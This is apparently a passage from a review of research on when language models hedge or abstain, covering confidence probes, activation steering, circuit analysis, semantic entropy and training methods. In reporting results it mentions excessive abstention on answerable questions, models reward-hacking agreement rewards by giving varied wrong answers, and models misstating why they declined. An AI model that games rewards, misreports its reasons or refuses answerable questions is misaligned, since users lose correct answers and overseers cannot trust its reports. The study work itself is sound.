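How often a model hedges or declines to answer is only loosely related to how much its sampled answers disagree. Comparing these two behaviours can't show whether one internal state causes both, so researchers have studied models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They measure activations to find out what information these numbers contain, and change them to see whether the model then answers or abstains.

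### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind study, tests whether a model's confidence affects its decision to abstain. The researchers turned 1,000 short factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four numbered options. In the first phase, a model had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to that choice. In the second phase, they asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. Because they measured confidence in the first phase, the abstention option couldn't influence it.

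The models were overconfident, so the researchers adjusted the probabilities by dividing the raw scores by a constant, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. They chose the constant that best matched confidence to accuracy on another 1,000 questions. For GPT-4o, the constant was 4.1.

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the fifth option, it abstained on 56.6%, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Many of these abstentions were false. GPT-4o gave 637 right answers in the first phase but only 434 answers of any kind in the second, so it must have abstained on at least 203 questions it had got right.

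Confidence predicted abstention better than anything else the researchers measured. When GPT-4o's confidence was 10 percentage points higher, its probability of abstaining was about 12 points lower. In standardised units, the effect of confidence was about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its topic or the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia. But confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. On a scale where 0 means predicting the same abstention rate for every question and 1 means perfect prediction, confidence alone scored 0.106 and difficulty alone 0.019.

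The difficulty score was the share of right answers when GPT-4o answered each question 20 times with the options in different orders. This score doesn't measure disagreement, because a question would count as very difficult if GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer all 20 times. The weak effect of difficulty therefore doesn't show that disagreement has a weak effect.

Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, although their abstention rates ranged from 27% for Gemma to 82% for DeepSeek. The researchers left out a Llama model because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

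The prompt in the second phase warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. A model that chose the fifth option may therefore have been rejecting the other four rather than admitting ignorance. A later phase avoided this problem by telling the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o's confidence, measured in the first phase, and the threshold had about equally large effects on abstention, while question difficulty had almost none. GPT-4o abstained more often than the instruction required. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

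### What repeated sampling would have shown

The study measured confidence using adjusted answer probabilities, not disagreement among sampled answers. Each answer was a single digit, so sampling at temperature 1 would reproduce the raw probabilities, which were much worse than the adjusted ones at predicting abstention. The table uses the same scale from 0 to 1, and "other predictors" are difficulty, topic and the ease of finding relevant text.

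| Model | Other predictors alone | With raw probability | With adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.153 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.191 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.121 |

When there are two possible answers, the adjustment lowers GPT-4o's raw probability for its choice from 0.99 to 0.75, or from 0.9999 to 0.90. Ten samples at temperature 1 would all agree about 90% of the time in the first case and 99.9% in the second, so they would rarely reveal this difference, which affects whether the model abstains. Sampling at temperature 4.1 would reveal it for one-digit answers but would make longer answers incoherent.

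The table may exaggerate the weakness of raw probabilities, because the analysis assumed a simple relationship between each probability and abstention. A more flexible analysis could capture some of the difference between 0.99 and 0.9999, but it would need the exact probabilities, which can't be determined from ten matching samples.

Sampling can at best reveal the probabilities of a model's answers, and those don't capture everything that affects abstention. The researchers recorded Gemma's activations in the first phase, just before it answered, and used them to predict whether it would abstain in the second. The activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.75 after the researchers controlled for the probabilities of all four options, the entropy of those probabilities and the model's stated confidence. The additional information in the activations did not seem to concern whether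 the answer was right, and the researchers don't know what it represents.

### Changing the activations

To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers altered Gemma's activations. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which its best answer was much more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the gap was small. They subtracted the small-gap group's average activations from the large-gap group's to get a direction that should represent higher confidence. They then added or subtracted this direction while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

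Gemma normally abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The direction therefore has a large causal effect on abstention. But because the researchers built it from a gap that includes the probability of abstaining, it may represent a tendency to choose the fifth option rather than confidence.

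The study uses a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, to try to rule this out. Shifts in probability between the fifth option and the real answers accounted for 67% of the effect, or 71% after controlling for difficulty. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option had the highest probability. Moving enough probability to or from that option would change the abstention rate, whatever the direction represents. A direction built from the first phase, when Gemma couldn't abstain, would provide a stronger test.

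The intervention also affected how often Gemma abstained much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. With the strongest push towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. With the strongest push towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If the push didn't change the answers themselves, Gemma got about 51% of the additional questions right, only slightly below its 59.2% on the questions it answered even when pushed towards low confidence.

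### The first word of an answer or a refusal

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how models choose between answering and declining in free-form responses. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half the questions were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the accompanying passage didn't contain it, or a necessary document was missing.

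Refusals tend to begin with one of a few tokens, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" or the "I" of "I don't know". The researchers collected 17 of these and treated every other token as the start of an answer. Before the model wrote anything, they computed

margin = (highest raw score of any answering token) − (highest raw score of any declining token)

The margin is positive when the best first token for answering is more likely than the best one for declining. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as likely. The sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or decline in 97.6% of cases.

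The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. It was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues, who describe hallucination as "a failure of control rather than of knowledge", take this as evidence that models detect that a question is unanswerable and answer anyway.

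But an error rate of 27% is about what a signal this imprecise should produce. If the margins for answerable and unanswerable questions followed two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.811, a cut-off halfway between them would misclassify about 27% of each kind. The models' errors were similarly balanced, with margins that favoured declining on about 29% of the answerable questions. Qwen 3.5 9B wrongly favoured answering least often, but it favoured declining on 45% of the answerable questions. If a clear signal had been present but unused, the models should have made many more errors of one kind.

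### Finding the parts that affect the choice

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the parts of each network that influence the margin. They considered attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. They attached a gate to each promising part, an adjustable number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the part's output. They then trained only the gates, not the model's own parameters, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

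They then continued training twice from the same point, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them all. If a gate stays open despite pressure to close, its part helps to separate the two kinds of question. If a gate stays closed despite pressure to open, its part makes the separation worse. If a gate opens in the first run and closes in the second, its part matters little.

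Only 2% to 12% of each model's parts met either condition. Removing the parts that helped the separation reduced the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random parts. These parts therefore affect how well a model distinguishes the questions it should decline.

Nguyen and colleagues call the parts of a model that favor answering "commitment-promoting" and those that favor declining "abstention-promoting". Because the commitment-promoting parts tend to be in earlier layers, the researchers conclude that a tendency to answer builds up first and that a later correction is often too weak. Some results fit this account. Tripling the output of the commitment-promoting parts made models answer more often, and tripling the output of the abstention-promoting parts made them decline more often.

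Removing parts gave less consistent results. Without the commitment-promoting parts, models should decline more, but 31.7% of all decisions switched from declining to answering and only 3.4% switched from answering to declining. The gates sort parts by how they affect the separation between questions, which isn't the same as whether they push towards answering or declining. The experiments show that a small set of parts influences the decision, but they give weaker evidence that a correction occurs late and is insufficient.

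### How semantic entropy compared

Nguyen and colleagues used semantic entropy as a baseline, with ten samples per question at temperature 1. Its average AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions ranged from 0.42 to 0.60 across models, so it was often no better than guessing. They also trained a small classifier on labelled questions, with each influential part's contribution to the margin as input. The table gives each method's average accuracy over the ten models, where guessing would give 50%.

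| Why half of the questions are unanswerable | Semantic entropy | Sign of the margin | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 52.9% | 70.7% | 92.3% |
| The passage lacks the answer | 61.5% | 66.5% | 74.5% |
| A document is missing | 50.2% | 70.4% | 77.4% |

Refusals may explain much of semantic entropy's poor result. If every sampled answer is a refusal, the entropy would be 0, which would count as a sign that the question is answerable. This probably happened often, since the margin favoured declining on 73% of the unanswerable questions. It is unclear from the description of the baseline whether refusals counted as an ordinary group of answers.

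The comparison also tests semantic entropy on a task it wasn't designed for. If a model gives varied wrong answers to an answerable question, high entropy would be a useful warning, but this test would count it as a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their study. Their results show that low entropy doesn't mean a question is answerable, but they don't contradict the evidence that entropy predicts errors.

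### Predicting disagreement before the model answers

A semantic entropy probe estimates how much a model's answers would vary in meaning, without sampling any answers. To train one, researchers sample many answers to each of several thousand questions, compute the semantic entropy of each set of answers, and label each question as high or low entropy. They then fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the model's activations at the end of the question. For a new question, the model processes the question once, and the probe makes its estimate before the model starts its answer.

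*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares such probes with full sampling on seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It also tests a probe trained directly to predict whether the model's answers were right. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting wrong answers on trivia and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, which were asked without their multiple-choice options.

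| Method | Trivia | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 32 samples | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Semantic entropy probe, no samples | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Correctness probe, no samples | 0.771 | 0.679 |

The semantic entropy probe kept most of the benefit of drawing 32 samples. This suggests that much of the disagreement among answers depends on the model's state after it has processed the question, and that random sampling only reveals it. The result also supports the condition, in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration, that a model can predict the distribution of its own short answers before it starts to write.

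A probe trained to predict semantic entropy also learns to reproduce its mistakes, because a question that always gets the same wrong answer is labeled "low entropy". The probe can still do better than its training data on some questions. Phillips and colleagues trained a small network to predict how a model's answers would be distributed by meaning. On trivia, the spread of the predicted distribution had an average AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.699 for the spread of 32 sampled answers.

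Phillips and colleagues attribute part of this gain to questions on which all 32 answers agree. The network can still predict some variation for these questions if their activations resemble those of questions that usually produce varied answers. Sampling more answers might never reveal this uncertainty, but the averages don't show how often the network detects a confident error in this way.

### Knowledge that sampling misses

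A model may also have learned a fact that doesn't appear in its samples. If the right answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it will be missing from 100 samples about 90% of the time and from 1,000 samples about 37% of the time. The model might still recognise the answer if someone suggested it, or give it in response to a different prompt.

The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues induced clearly show that whether a model gives a fact it knows can depend on the prompt. The model gives the fact consistently when asked plainly, but someone who sampled answers only after the child's request for help would conclude that it had never learned it. Sampling measures what a model tends to write in one context, and the model may have learned much more than that.

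Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* why a model's activations could reveal more than its sampled answers. A network computes its token probabilities from its activations, and those probabilities determine which meanings appear among the answers. Each step can lose information about the question but can't add any. In their example, a very small Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question in every sample, although its activations were close to a pattern associated with uncertainty. A single example doesn't show how common such cases are.

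Simple probes have found little hidden information about which answers are right. In the Google DeepMind study, a probe on Gemma's activations predicted correct answers with an AUROC of at most 0.59, while the probability of the chosen option reached about 0.62. Phillips and colleagues tested a correctness probe that did slightly worse than using 32 samples on trivia and slightly better on exam questions. More complex probes might find more, but these results give little reason to think that models usually have a reliable internal signal that they are wrong.

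If a model's samples agree on a wrong answer, a system that uses them to decide when to abstain can't distinguish a fact the model never learned from one it learned but doesn't produce. A fact it never learned has to come from an outside source, whereas a different prompt may be enough to bring out one it has learned. Disagreement is ambiguous in the same way, because varied answers show that the model doesn't reliably produce one answer in that context, but it may still have learned the right one.

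### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can succeed because the model has information it doesn't act on, as Nguyen and colleagues propose. It can also succeed because researchers have trained a new detector on activations that play no part in the model's decision. The activations contain much about the question, including its topic and wording, and a classifier with labelled examples can learn which of these features go with unanswerable questions or wrong answers, even if the model never learned that connection.

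The classifier's performance is the best evidence for unused information. On the test questions, its average AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.782 for the margin, and it reduced the share of answerable questions that the models would decline to answer from 32% to 13%. It also improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two sets of questions it hadn't seen in training, which indicates that it had learned more than the quirks of its training questions.

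However, a classifier of the same kind that used other, randomly chosen parts of the network reached 0.757, almost as high as the margin. Information about whether a question is answerable is therefore widespread in the network, including in parts with no special influence on the decision. The trained classifier was also much more accurate on questions that nobody knows the answer to than on the other two kinds. A model may be able to recognise questions about unsolved problems or future events easily from their wording, without assessing its own knowledge.

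Such information can be useful even if the model doesn't use it. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small probe to estimate, while a model was still reasoning, whether its final answer would be right, and stopped the model when the estimate fell too low. On difficult mathematics problems, a Phi-3 model was right 16% of the time. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, accuracy on the rest rose to 64%, compared with 34% for the competing methods. An outside rule decides when to stop, so this result doesn't show that the model had any tendency to stop on its own.

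To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's decisions change. By this test, the interventions on Gemma and on the ten models in the circuit study show that internal information affects a model's general tendency to answer or decline. They give much less evidence that this tendency depends on an accurate assessment of what the model knows, because pushing Gemma towards abstaining hardly improved its choice of which questions to answer.

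Neither intervention measured disagreement among sampled answers, so neither shows whether disagreement and abstention have a common cause. For a more direct test, researchers could require a model to answer, measure how much its sampled answers disagree, and find a direction in its activations that predicts this disagreement. They could then change the activations along that direction and allow the model to decline. If disagreement and abstention both increased on the same questions, a shared internal state would be a plausible explanation. If only disagreement changed, the two would have to depend on different parts of the computation.

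## Training models to abstain by means of sampled disagreement

A system that abstains when disagreement passes a cut-off has to sample several answers every time a user asks a question. Training can remove the need for this repeated sampling. A developer measures disagreement once, on a set of practice questions, and trains the model to decline those on which its answers varied. Afterwards the model writes a single response, either an answer or "I don't know".

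### Fine-tuning on semantic entropy

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) describe an early version of this method in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*. For each training question, they sampled one answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at temperature 0.1 and ten more at temperature 1. If the semantic entropy of the ten answers exceeded a threshold, they set the target response to "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, they used the model's low-temperature answer as the target. They then trained the model to reproduce these targets.

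They tried nine entropy limits, from 0.25 to 2.25. With ten samples, entropy is 0.33 if nine answers match and one differs, and it exceeds 2.25 only if all ten are different. The lowest limit therefore taught the model to decline if even one answer differed, and the highest taught it to decline only if no two answers matched.

The recipe's main advantage is that the targets require no answer key. Choosing the best limit still did, because Tjandra and colleagues compared the trained models on 500 labelled questions from each set. For D questions, of which a model gets C right and I wrong, their score is

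√((I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²))

A perfect model scores 0. A model that answers everything scores its error rate, and one that declines everything scores 0.71. The table gives averages over several question sets, where "new" means the model had no practice questions from that set.

| Basis for declining | Sentences | Sentences, new | Brief answers | Brief answers, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.380 | 0.425 | 0.467 | 0.525 |
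| Semantic entropy, large judge | 0.364 | 0.406 | 0.428 | 0.473 |
| Semantic entropy, small judge | 0.411 | 0.432 | 0.427 | 0.482 |
| Entropy of exact wordings | 0.521 | 0.541 | 0.438 | 0.485 |
| Whether the answer was wrong | 0.399 | 0.438 | 0.469 | 0.508 |

The improvement over the untrained model is small. A model that gets 380 of 1,000 questions wrong scores 0.380. If it declined 150 questions, 100 of which it would have got wrong, it would score 0.363, about the same as the best result for sentences. Tjandra and colleagues report that hallucination rates fell by up to 30.1%, but that figure is the fall in the combined score compared with training on the entropy of exact wordings, which had made the model worse. The results also depend on how well the answers are grouped. When the smaller model judged which answers matched, training made results for sentences worse overall.

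Semantic entropy beat R-Tuning (last row) even though R-Tuning uses an answer key, possibly because R-Tuning checks only one answer per question. If that answer is a lucky guess, R-Tuning teaches the model to keep guessing, whereas ten sampled answers would probably have disagreed with one another.

### What happens to confident errors

The recipe treats every question with low entropy as one the model can answer. If all ten samples say that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, the recipe trains the model on that false answer and makes it more probable. R-Tuning would have replaced that answer with an admission of ignorance.

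In the earlier example, a model's samples disagree on 40 questions out of 100 and agree on 60. If the model learned its targets perfectly, it would decline the 40, including 10 it would have got right, and still get 12 of the other 60 wrong. A cut-off on disagreement applied outside the model would give the same result. Training saves computation, but the targets contain no information about which of the 60 answers are false.

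### False abstentions on new kinds of question

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) found a more serious problem when they repeated the training method. They trained models on Pararel, a set of factual statements each missing a word, and tested them on ordinary questions as well. The table gives the percentage of all questions that a Llama 3 model answered correctly.

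| Training | Pararel | Trivia | Google searches | Science exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 68.4 | 37.1 | 65.3 |
| Imitation, semantic entropy | 45.9 | 24.0 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Imitation, right or wrong (R-Tuning) | 40.5 | 26.3 | 10.8 | 14.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, semantic entropy | 35.1 | 47.3 | 13.0 | 46.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, agreement of each answer and correctness | 59.4 | 61.7 | 21.7 | 52.4 |

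The model trained on semantic entropy lost few of its correct answers on Pararel but most of them on the other datasets. Its published scores imply that, out of every 100 trivia questions, it declined about 40 of the 68 it had previously answered correctly. R-Tuning had the same effect, so disagreement isn't the cause. A model that imitates one kind of example may learn to decline anything unfamiliar. Tjandra and colleagues did not see this loss, perhaps because their training questions were more like their test questions.

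Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own responses instead of giving it targets to copy, reduced the damage. The method in the last row also replaces entropy with a separate judgement on each answer. The model writes an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and An and Xu count "unsure" as an abstention. An answer that appears at least five times in ten samples earns a point for "sure", and any other answer earns one for "unsure". When answers about sotorasib split 6–3–1, the six G12C answers earn the point for "sure" and the other four earn it for "unsure". When they split 5–5, the rule rewards "sure" for both answers, although at least one is wrong.

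This method preserved many more right answers than the others on new questions. An and Xu attribute this to the finer judgement, but their reward also gives points for correct answers. Those points probably explain why the share of right answers on Pararel rose from 48.8% to 59.4%, and they may account for some of the other gains.

### Training a model to state its uncertainty

A model that states a probability leaves the user to decide how much risk is acceptable. Jenane and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to do this in three steps. They first sampled several answers to each question and calculated a kernel entropy from the answers' embeddings. They then used questions with known answers to convert each entropy S into a probability of error:

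u = 1 / (1 + e^−(AS + B))

The constants A and B are those that best fit the observed errors. In the last step, they showed the model a question with an answer it had already written and asked it to reason about how likely that answer was to be wrong. The reward was

1 − max(0.05, |stated probability − u|)

If u is 0.40, a stated value of 0.30 earns a reward of 0.90, and values from 0.35 to 0.45 earn the maximum of 0.95. Because the answer stays fixed, this training can't reduce accuracy. Jenane and colleagues compared the resulting model with one they had rewarded for matching its stated probability to whether the answer was wrong. Both models were trained on trivia and Google searches, so this training did not include the grade-school mathematics.

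| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Correctness | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

Training on entropy gave much better calibration than training on correctness, but very slightly worse ranking of answers. In mathematics, assigning every problem roughly the average error rate would also give a small calibration error, so the small error doesn't show that the model could distinguish its wrong solutions from its correct ones. The AUROC of 0.667 indicates only a modest ability to do so.

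This method treats confident errors more sensibly than the 2024 recipe. If 20% of unanimous answers are wrong and the fitted curve reflects this, the model learns to give unanimous answers a 20% chance of error instead of treating them as known. But all unanimous answers get the same target, so the training doesn't teach the model which ones are wrong.

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, used answer frequencies instead of entropy. They drew 100 samples for each of 20,000 questions, used an answer key to convert each answer's share of the samples into a probability of being right, and trained models to add one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the confidence that the trained models stated in a single answer had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.60 to 0.67 for semantic grouping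 of 20 samples from the original models. The trained models were 1 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the original models were when simply asked to state a confidence. Drawing two million training samples per question set takes a lot of compute, but the developer does it only once.

A model can also learn to state its confidence from an answer key, without any measure of disagreement. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a model 2p − p² points for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is its stated confidence. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers that the model gave with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Unlike a target based on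 entropy, this reward penalises a confident error even if every sample repeats it. But the correctness-trained model in Jenane and colleagues' experiment was poorly calibrated on new questions, so an answer key doesn't guarantee calibration either.

### Rewarding agreement together with correctness

Training can also change how much a model's answers vary. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* samples eight answers to each training question and gives each right answer a point. It also gives every answer an agreement reward, equal to the share of the other seven answers that match it if it is right, or differ from it if it is wrong.

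Suppose five of eight answers correctly give G12C and three give G12D. Each right answer matches four of the other seven and earns 0.57 for agreement, or 1.57 in total if both rewards have equal weight. Each wrong answer differs from five of the other seven and earns 0.71 for disagreement. If the three wrong answers all differed from one another, each would earn 1.

The paper trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 questions that require combining several facts. It tested them on more such questions and on three new sets: trivia, Google searches and web search queries with longer answers. Confidence was e^(−entropy), calculated from 16 samples. The table gives averages over all four sets.

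| Model | Training | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.173 | 0.747 |
| Llama | Correctness | 0.186 | 0.767 |
| Llama | Correctness and agreement | 0.108 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | None | 0.259 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Correctness | 0.258 | 0.782 |
| Qwen | Correctness and agreement | 0.111 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | None | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| Mistral | Correctness | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| Mistral | Correctness and agreement | 0.130 | 0.805 |

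The gains extended to the new question sets and to four other measures of disagreement, so the models had not simply adapted to one score. Average accuracy was within 2 percentage points of that achieved by training on correctness alone. The gap was larger on the kind of question used in training, where the Llama model got 27% right, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone and 19% before training.

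These models don't learn to decline, so a developer still has to sample answers and set a cut-off. But the cut-off withholds fewer right answers. On trivia, a cut-off that let through 10% of the Qwen model's wrong answers kept about 70% of its right ones. Every other method in the comparison kept less than 40% of the right answers at the same limit.

With the point for correctness removed and only the agreement reward kept, the Llama model's accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 practice questions. The sotorasib example shows why training favoured wrong answers. Three wrong answers that all differ earn 1 each, while the five right answers earn only 0.57. A model that gives eight different wrong answers gets the full reward every time. Disagreement still predicted errors in this model, but hardly any of its answers were right.

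### Rewarding agreement without a check on truth

That agreement reward still used an answer key. An and Xu removed the points for correct answers from their own method, so that it needed no key, and the model abstained on almost every question. It could earn full points either by repeating one answer and saying "sure" or by varying its answers and saying "unsure", and training led it to the second. They had included the points for correct answers to prevent the opposite outcome, in which a model repeats one wrong answer and says it is sure.

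A majority-vote reward gives a point to each sampled answer that matches the most common one, so an answer can't earn points by disagreeing. Guo and colleagues approximate a small step of reinforcement learning by multiplying each response's probability by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η is the step size, and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the most common answer starts at 60% and η is 0.5, its probability rises to 71% after one step, 80% after two and over 99% after ten. The increase is the same whether that answer is G12C or G12D.

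Such training can raise accuracy. Suppose the right answer makes up 80% of the samples on 70 out of 100 questions. On the other 30, one wrong answer makes up 50% and the right answer 20%. A single sampled answer is right 62% of the time. If training makes the most common answer unanimous on every question, accuracy rises to 70%. If the wrong answer instead leads on 70 questions and the right answer on 30, with the same shares, accuracy falls from 38% to 30%. The reward therefore helps only if the most common answer is already right more often than a single sampled answer.

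In both cases, the top-answer share no longer helps identify wrong answers. Before training, the share was 80% when the model's most common answer was right and 50% when that answer was wrong, so a cut-off between those values would have separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. After training, the share is always 100%, so its AUROC is 0.5. The model may contain more information than its unanimous answers suggest, but sampling at the same temperature no longer reveals it.

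A reward for low entropy has the same weakness, and a model can get it in even simpler ways, since entropy is also 0 if the model gives one stock answer, or "I don't know", to every question. In a base model, agreement can be evidence of truth because the training loss penalises confidence in continuations that the text doesn't support. If training rewards agreement itself, the model is rewarded as much for repeating a false answer as for repeating a true one. After such training, low entropy shows that the training worked, and a developer needs new labelled questions to find out whether it still predicts accuracy.

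### Penalising wrong answers

Developers can also train models to abstain without measuring disagreement. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) do this with a method they call reinforced hesitation. It uses the earlier penalty-based scoring as a training reward, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt had little effect on eleven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of them abstained, even when the penalty was 100 points. Several abstained more often on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%.

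Training had a much larger effect. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult mathematics problems, with a separate version trained for each penalty. The last column shows how often the version without a penalty solved the problems that each penalised version usually declined, which indicates how many abstentions were false.

| Penalty | Right | Wrong | Declined | Declined problems that were solvable |
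|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 34% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 55% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 75% |

A penalty of 1 almost halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by less than one per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 avoided about 2.5 more wrong answers per 100 but lost 19 right ones. Mohamadi and colleagues also describe a logic puzzle on which a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 62.5% of attempts to 4.7%, but this one illustrative puzzle doesn't represent the average effect.

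Abstention was more common on medical questions, which a smaller Qwen model often got wrong. With a penalty of 5, the model answered 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. On a new set of longer clinical questions, it answered 6% and got 86% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it declined to answer almost every question.

The reward depends on whether the model abstains, so it does not encourage accurate explanations for abstaining. Of the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, 59% cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", and only 23% described the puzzle as too difficult.

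### Learned abstention compared with a cut-off

Mohamadi and colleagues compared their reinforced-hesitation models with a model that had learned to state its confidence and abstained when that confidence was below λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The two approaches performed almost equally well when the penalty was 1. When it was 10, both gave wrong answers to just under 3% of the mathematics problems, but reinforced hesitation solved 62.9% and the confidence cut-off solved 42.7%.

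The comparison disadvantages the cut-off because the formula assumes perfect calibration. For a penalty of 10, the formula sets the cut-off at 0.91, but many right answers had a lower stated confidence. A cut-off chosen on labelled problems might have kept more of them. It would also work with a single model, whereas reinforced hesitation needs a separate model for each penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with prompts that stated the penalty, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separate models.

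Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, made a fairer comparison by setting each cut-off so that both approaches answered the same share of questions. They also separated two reasons why a trained model might make fewer errors. If r₀ is the original error rate and c is the share of questions answered, the error rate among the answers given is

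r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong before training and declines 30 afterwards, including 24 of those 40. It then makes 16 errors in 70 answers, an error rate of 23%. If training also corrects 7 of those errors, the rate falls to 13%, although the model is no better at choosing what to decline.

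Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, Google searches and questions about obscure subjects. One method they compared, TruthRL, trains a model by awarding 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Before this training, the models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions they later declined. For abstentions based on a cut-off on semantic entropy, the figure was 84.6%. Measuring disagreement therefore identified likely errors about as well as training a model to abstain. The TruthRL models made fewer errors overall because the training had also improved their answers.

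Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and afterwards applied a cut-off based on either semantic entropy or a probe trained to predict correctness. The table shows the average error rate among the questions answered. Within each row, every method answers the same share of questions as the method in the first column. UCPO also uses reinforcement learning.

| Method | Learned abstention | Entropy, original model | Entropy, after accuracy training | Probe, after accuracy training |
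|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Abstaining when semantic entropy exceeded a cut-off worked better than R-Tuning and UCPO, even without training. After the model was trained for accuracy, the cut-off came close to TruthRL, and the probe did slightly better than TruthRL on average. A Qwen 2.5 model that answered 73 out of 100 trivia questions got 61 right with TruthRL. With the semantic entropy cut-off, the original model got 57 right and the accuracy-trained model got 60.

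Accuracy training sometimes made disagreement a worse guide to when a model should abstain. For the Llama model on trivia, accuracy training raised the error rate with semantic entropy from 7.1% to 9.7%, measured at the same share of questions answered as R-Tuning. The error rate with the probe fell from 8.2% to 6.0%, because Zhang and colleagues refitted the probe to the trained model. Refitting a probe requires labelled answers, while semantic entropy needs them only to set the cut-off.

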